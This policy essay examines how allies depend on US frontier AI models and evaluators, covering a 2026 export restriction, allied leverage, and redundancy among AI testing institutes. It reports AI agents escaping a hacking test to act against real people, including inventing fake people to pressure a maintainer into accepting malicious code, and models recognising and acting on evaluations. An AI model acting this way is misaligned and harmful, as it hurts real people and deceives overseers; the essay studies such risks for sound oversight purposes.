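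Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency received it only in September, when Anthropic already had a newer version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around their safeguards, and computing power for government tests. It announced no matching promises to allied governments. The dispute therefore increased Washington's influence over the company, while the allies' influence stayed roughly the same.

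### How did the allies respond?

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the *New York Post* that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", in a story that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

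Other leaders looked for a group arrangement. At the G7 summit, which opened in Evian, France, on 15 June, several delegations talked to Lutnick over dinner about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced models. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne that these partners could be countries or companies (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify.

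Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

None of this led to open confrontation. At a lunch with AI executives on 17 June, the G7 leaders showed little sign of the dispute and agreed on the need to keep the best models from China, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The following week, while the restrictions on Fable 5 were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals, as Axios reported. They strengthened their ties to the United States, and perhaps their dependence on it, days after learning how risky that dependence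 could be.

The professional relationships seem to have survived. The Five Eyes cyber security chiefs issued their joint warning about frontier AI on 22 June, when citizens of four of the five countries were still barred from Fable 5. The German Marshall Fund judged that trust between European and American cyber specialists remained strong because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. This is one think tank's assessment rather than a measurement, but it suggests that allies could keep trusting American experts while losing confidence in the US as a supplier of AI.

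### Were the allies a target or an afterthought?

Leicht argued in the days after the order that the allies were "mere collateral damage" of a domestic decision. In his account, officials wanted to shut down Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity worry at home, and they chose export controls because no other tool was as powerful at short notice. They did not intend to frighten the allies, and did not seriously consider that the order might do so.

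Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Such a review might have given diplomats a chance to ask about Britain or Japan.

A feud between the administration and Anthropic may also have played a part. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order might have had less to do with foreign use of AI than with Anthropic itself. Leicht gives a different motive, but the allies are bystanders in both accounts.

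Others saw a policy of putting Americans first. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* connects the order with an executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier, which asked developers to show their most capable models to the American government before any other trusted partner. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) argues that American restrictions would have come eventually, although few expected them so abruptly.

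Leicht's reading explains 12 June better than it explains what followed. After Starmer asked for an exemption, American officials must have known about the effect on Britain, but they still refused. They may have had a security reason, since someone in London could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as someone anywhere else. But the list of 26 June showed that the US government could approve organisations individually, and the first it approved were all American.

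By September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The *Financial Times* also reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, though comparable American organisations had received it. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a report in *The Telegraph* that the administration dropped its request in October. It is unclear whether British pressure caused the change.

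The two readings call for different remedies. If officials knowingly restrict an ally, the ally can try to make restrictions more harmful to the United States. If they never think about the ally, a hostage is useless unless somebody in Washington reminds them of it before they act. Leicht even argues that no interdependence or economic incentive truly binds the current administration, which is close to saying that its δ, the weight it gives the future, is very low.

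A backup would not have prevented the order either. A backup can discourage a cut-off meant to put pressure on an ally, because the pressure no longer works. But in June Washington wanted control over a model it considered unsafe, or over the company that made it. A British or French alternative would have made the 18 days easier to bear, but would not have reduced what Washington stood to gain.

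### What could allies withhold?

No ally is reported to have threatened to withhold anything in June. The episode therefore shows what happens when allies depend on the United States and make requests without threats. Whether a credible threat to withhold something the United States needed would have worked remains untested.

An ally's contribution can restrain a larger partner only if it is hard to replace and losing it would harm the partner soon enough to influence the decision. The ally also has to be able to withstand the consequences of withholding it, or nobody will believe the threat.

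Chipmaking supplies come closest. In Leicht's plan for a shared frontier model, members would protect their access to American chips by threatening to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries took part, memory chips. The main attraction is that this would partly hurt Nvidia, the American chip designer, which has much more influence with the administration than Anthropic does and could argue the allies' case within the US.

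Carrying out the threat would be slow and expensive, however. A chip factory can keep running without its next machine, so a ban on new deliveries would have had little effect in 18 days. Withholding memory chips or spare parts would work faster. The allies would lose sales and soon run short of chips themselves, and Leicht expects Washington to respond in other areas, such as trade or security.

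Customers also give allies influence. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Worried companies may switch to other suppliers even if no ally organises a boycott. The Japanese firm Sakana AI was soon advertising frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", according to Axios. But its system switches between other companies' models, including American ones, so a wider ban could weaken it. Customers who returned to Fable 5 on 1 July also imposed only the mild, two-round kind of punishment.

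Allies could also stop helping the United States restrict exports to China. The German Marshall Fund argues that controls on frontier AI cannot be credible without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Washington could not replace this help with money. But most allies share its worries about China, so they would be more believable if they demanded a say in how the controls work than if they threatened to abandon them.

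Data-centre sites, which feature in several compute-for-access proposals, give an ally less leverage while they are only planned, because an American company can build elsewhere with some delay. A site that already serves American customers is harder to give up. Evaluating AI models gives an ally even less leverage. Anthropic cited British testing in defence of Fable 5, but the United States has its own testers, and in September the White House was prepared to put American review ahead of early British access.

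Allies could probably hurt the United States fastest by withdrawing contributions unrelated to AI, most clearly Pine Gap and the cable traffic from Cornwall. But Australia and Britain would lose even more than the United States if the intelligence exchange stopped, and the UKUSA Agreement did not let Britain suspend only part of it without American consent. A British government that wanted Fable 5 back would have had to put the exchange at risk by threatening to stop it, and American officials would have been right not to believe the threat.

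## When does a specialised ally become a single point of failure?

A specialised ally becomes a single point of failure when its partners need its work and none of them could take it over before the gap did harm. Few of the allies' current AI roles fit this description. If Singapore stopped leading the multilingual exercises, another institute could probably take over in time for the next one. Britain's testing of unreleased models comes much closer to fitting it, and in 2026 an accident and then an American request interrupted that testing.

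The usual protection is a backup, which helps only if it keeps working when the main supplier fails. Allied AI institutes could fail together because they need access from the same few developers, use some of the same software, and test models that increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

### How can a partner's work fail?

| Failure | Example | When partners notice |
|---|---|---|
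| Breakdown or attack | NSA's network crash in January 2000 | Within hours or days |
| Political withdrawal | The American restriction of June 2026 | Within hours |
| Error that nobody else can detect | Singapore's low score in 2024, if no other institute had run the test | Perhaps never |
| Loss of skill among partners who stopped doing the work | No confirmed case in AI | When they try to take the work back |

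When partners lose a skill because they rely on a specialist, the loss does no harm while the specialist keeps working. If the specialist stops, an interruption that would have been short becomes a long one, because the partners have nobody left who can step in.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) failed to keep AI agents within a test of how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. To see the models' full ability, staff had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a real maintainer, who rejected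 the code.

On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests for about nine weeks while several teams rebuilt the controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

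No ally is known to have taken over the paused tests. Australia and the EU's AI Office had run hacking tests in the 2025 joint exercise, but only on models that anyone could download.

By the time Britain had rebuilt its controls, it also had a political problem, because the White House had asked to review new models before Britain tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September, according to a Politico story that Kelly (2026) summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) adds that the White House wanted to be sure that American systems were secure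 before partners received the models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days. The pause and the American request overlapped for about a week. British testing never stopped entirely, since the institute published results on GPT-6 Astra in September. But a partner that relied on Britain to test every new model for hacking skills would have had gaps in testing from late July to mid-October.

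The July accident also suggests how quickly testing skills go out of date. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement soon enough. If Canada had stopped testing in 2025 because Britain was doing it, then restarted in July 2026 with its old instructions, it would probably have made the same mistake, perhaps without security staff able to catch it. A linguist who leaves a target for a year can still read the language, but a year-old method for testing AI agents may be unsafe.

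### How much does a backup help?

Suppose five allies each do one task for the whole group, and each has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five are available is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, which leaves a 22.6 percent chance that at least one task goes uncovered. The group would therefore have a gap about once every four or five years, even though each ally would be unavailable only about once every 20 years.

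Suppose each task has a second ally that is just as reliable and fails independently of the first. A task then goes uncovered only if both allies fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. Across all five tasks, the chance that at least one goes uncovered is 1 − 0.9975⁵, or 1.2 percent.

Real allies do not fail independently. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year of a common-cause failure, an event that disables every ally and backup at once. The chance of a gap rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9975⁵, or 3.2 percent. Most of that risk comes from the shared event, so even a third ally for every task would lower the total only to 2.1 percent.

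Events in 2026 suggest that both assumptions are too optimistic for tests of unreleased models. Britain's hacking tests were interrupted twice in three months. The American government also limited allied access to new models twice, in June and September. In September it wanted to review the models before any international partner saw them, so a German or Canadian backup would presumably have had to wait too. If the yearly chance of such a shared event were 20 percent, the chance of a gap would be 21 percent even with a backup for every task, and adding more foreign institutes could not bring it below 20 percent.

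The calculation also treats a gap of a day and a gap of a year the same. Three days after NSA's network crashed, analysts could still work through the stored signals. But a test meant to inform a model's release may come too late, because the developer may not wait for it. When Britain regained its access in October, Opus 5.5 had been on sale for almost three weeks.

### How much overlap is worth paying for?

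Suppose three allies want three capabilities, say testing for hacking, for biological weapons and for fraud, and each capability costs 10 units to build. If every ally builds all three, they spend 90 units. If each builds a different one and shares the results, they spend 30. Building one backup for each capability raises the total to 60. The table also shows the chance of a gap, using the same illustrative failure rates as before.

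| Arrangement | Total cost | Yearly chance of a gap, independent failures | With a 2% common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ally per capability | 30 | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Two allies per capability | 60 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| All three allies build everything | 90 | 0.04% | 2.0% |

The first 30 units of overlap remove most of the risk, and the next 30 remove very little. If two allies have each capability, the group can also lose any one member and the other two will still have all three capabilities between them.

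But these figures describe the group, and a government may care more about its own position. With one backup each, every ally still lacks one capability and depends on its partners for those results. If both partners refuse to share, it has no results for that capability. Only the 90-unit arrangement protects it against such a refusal, which may be why so many governments are opening their own institutes even though it looks wasteful.

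AI testing is probably limited more by people than by money, so a new backup team in one country may have to hire from the main team in another. That would make the main tester less reliable, an effect the table doesn't include.

### Would a second evaluator catch what the first one missed?

A similar calculation applies to backups against errors. Suppose one evaluator catches 80 percent of dangerous models. If a second is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, both miss only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so together they catch 96 percent. If both use the same flawed test, they miss the same models and together still catch only 80 percent.

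Most pairs of institutes would fall between these extremes. Suppose a flaw common to all evaluators hides 10 of 100 dangerous models, and each evaluator independently misses 10 of the other 90. Two evaluators would together catch about 89 of the 100, and a third would raise that only to about 90. The partners would do better to spend the third evaluator's budget on a different kind of test.

The institutes could well share flaws of this kind, because they share tools. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The British institute built one of its own tools on Petri, an open-source program for testing whether models behave as intended. Common software saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a scoring fault like Singapore's in 2024 could give every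 institute the same wrong answer.

Evaluators can also share a supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, all built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI had disclosed an incident that stemmed from a configuration mistake by the testing company Irregular. A commenter on the forum post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* names Irregular as Anthropic's partner too. This is weak evidence, but if the commenter is right, one company's mistakes affected tests for two of the leading developers.

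Evaluators may also share risky habits. According to UK AISI, open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in frontier AI testing. An allied institute that took over from Britain in July might well have used the same settings.

### What if the model recognises the test?

Some flaws would affect every evaluator even if they shared no tools or staff. For example, a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested will look safer to all of them than it is.

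Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In tests before the release of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it follows its intended goals) in 96 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

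A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read their internal activity. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts, these readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far the true detection rate falls below a figure like 80 percent.

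Evaluators are trying to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models play a research assistant inside an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also checked whether the models could tell the test from real use. Allies could share this work easily, but if they all adopted the same scenarios, a model that learned to recognise one would recognise it in every ally's tests.

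Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A second institute's evaluation would add nothing if both institutes dismissed these cases as play-acting.

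### How often do evaluators disagree?

Anthropic and the British institute investigated the July incident separately. Their findings, published on 23 October, agree on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, which matches the British figures. Both organisations also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

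Evaluators disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. The difference matters a great deal to an ally that reads only the conclusions, because better training would mean the danger has shrunk, while recognising the test would mean it has become harder to see. With a single evaluator, the ally would probably have received one explanation and not known that it was open to dispute.

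This is one case, and one of the two investigators built the model. The 2024 joint exercise compared institutes more systematically, but on reading and mathematics, not dangerous behaviour. No published study appears to measure how often independent evaluators disagree about whether a frontier model is dangerous. Allies would need that figure to know whether a second evaluator brings them closer to 96 percent or leaves them at 80.

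### What happened when drones hit Amazon's data centres?

Common-cause failure is easier to see in data centres. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. If a fire or power cut closes one, customers can carry on in another. The AWS region in the United Arab Emirates has three.

On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS zones. A third drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the standard recovery plans failed because they had allowed for the loss of only one zone. About 60 AWS services went down, 404 Media reported, and the outage disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

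Amazon warned that recovery would be slow because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again. Amazon helped customers move their work to other parts of the world, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

Copies in two Emirati zones protected a customer well against fire but poorly against war. A copy in Bahrain would have been safer, although the same conflict reached Bahrain too. A copy in Finland would have escaped the drones, but if Amazon also ran that site, the copy would still have depended on Amazon's software and on American law.

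In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, the United Arab Emirates is one of the better places to build data centres, but it also took damage in a war between other countries. Allies that divide up data centres may therefore need the most distant backups for the cheapest locations.

How much an ally would lose depends on what it was running. An institute using a finished model could restart elsewhere within hours if it had a copy there and somebody had spare chips. A team halfway through training a model would lose all progress since its last backup outside the region. It would then need a large block of connected chips, which is much harder to find at short notice than capacity for a few banking applications.

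### Which remedies are worth their cost?

| Remedy | Main cost | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping assignments | Extra staff and machines | Lost access to models; flaws common to both testers |
| Sharing raw test data and methods | Secure storage; risk of leaks | Tests of the next model |
| Rotating the lead | Slower work while a new leader learns | Attacks; tasks that only one ally can do |
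| Minimum national capability | A permanent team in every country | Work on a large scale; lost access |
| Reserved backup capacity | Chips that stand partly idle | Shared owners and laws; lack of skilled staff |
| Notice before withdrawal | Some freedom of action | Breakdowns, attacks, errors and emergencies |

Partial overlap can be enough. Suppose Britain leads on hacking tests and Australia repeats one in five of them. If a fault affects every British test, there is an 89 percent chance that Australia repeats at least one of the first ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so the allies would probably find it. They would have only a 20 percent chance of finding a mistake in a single test. Australia should use its own software for the repeats, because Britain's may reproduce the fault. Australia would also keep a trained team that could expand if Britain's stopped work.

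Sharing raw data takes fewer resources and addresses the errors that are hardest to find. For a test of an AI model, the prompts, code, settings and full transcripts would be the equivalent of the raw traffic that NSA and GCHQ exchanged. At Anthropic, preparing raw data for an outsider exposed a mistake that a summary would have hidden. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

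Allied institutes have started to share more of their methods. The AI Security Institute released parts of its testing software in June 2026, and in May it agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. But findings are closer to end product than to raw traffic. Dangerous test questions and developers' trade secrets will limit what else the institutes can exchange. Shared questions may also leak into developers' training data, which would make the tests easier for models to recognise. And test transcripts lose their value faster than stored signals traffic, because they reveal little about the next model.

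Developers could also share more with governments. An American AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Allies would benefit only if the US government shared the reports with them.

Rotating the lead is the most direct protection against loss of skill, because it forces several teams to run a whole exercise. The institutes could start with tests of hacking, where Britain has had the main role so far. A less experienced team will sometimes do the job worse. Rotation also won't work for every test. Canada, for example, could not lead one that depends on secret knowledge of nuclear weapons.

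A minimum national capability is a small team that can read a partner's raw results, repeat a harmless test and judge whether the partner is competent. The team depends on data sharing, and without the team a government can do little with shared transcripts. Such a team could not replace Britain's institute, which is much larger and still took nine weeks to make its own testing safe again, but it would give the government somewhere to start. A stronger national capability would give an ally less reason to keep its side of the bargain, but a team this small would hardly have that effect.

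Reserving capacity works better for data centres than for testing. An ally could rent chips in another country for low-priority work, on the condition that it can take them over in an emergency. That wastes less money than leaving them idle. The reserve should be far from the main site and, if possible, belong to a different company. The ally would also need to store its models and data there in advance and rehearse the move, because an untested reserve may not work. The cost is probably justified for urgent services, but may not be for a research project that can wait a month.

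A requirement to give notice before withdrawing places almost no burden on an ally until it wants to withdraw. The UKUSA Agreement required no notice, and the allies got none in June 2026. If Britain's nine weeks are a guide, two weeks' notice would give a partner time to save data and finish tests already under way, but not to build a replacement. Ninety days might be enough to build one if the partner already had a small team.

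A government is most likely to follow a notice rule when it wants to save money or change its priorities. A government that fears an immediate danger will probably ignore the rule, and a developer cannot honour a promise of notice if its own government orders it to stop at once. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain protect itself differently, by doing more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. That would make the institute less vulnerable to Washington. But if the institute tested fewer unreleased models as a result, Britain's partners would get less of the work they find hardest to replace.
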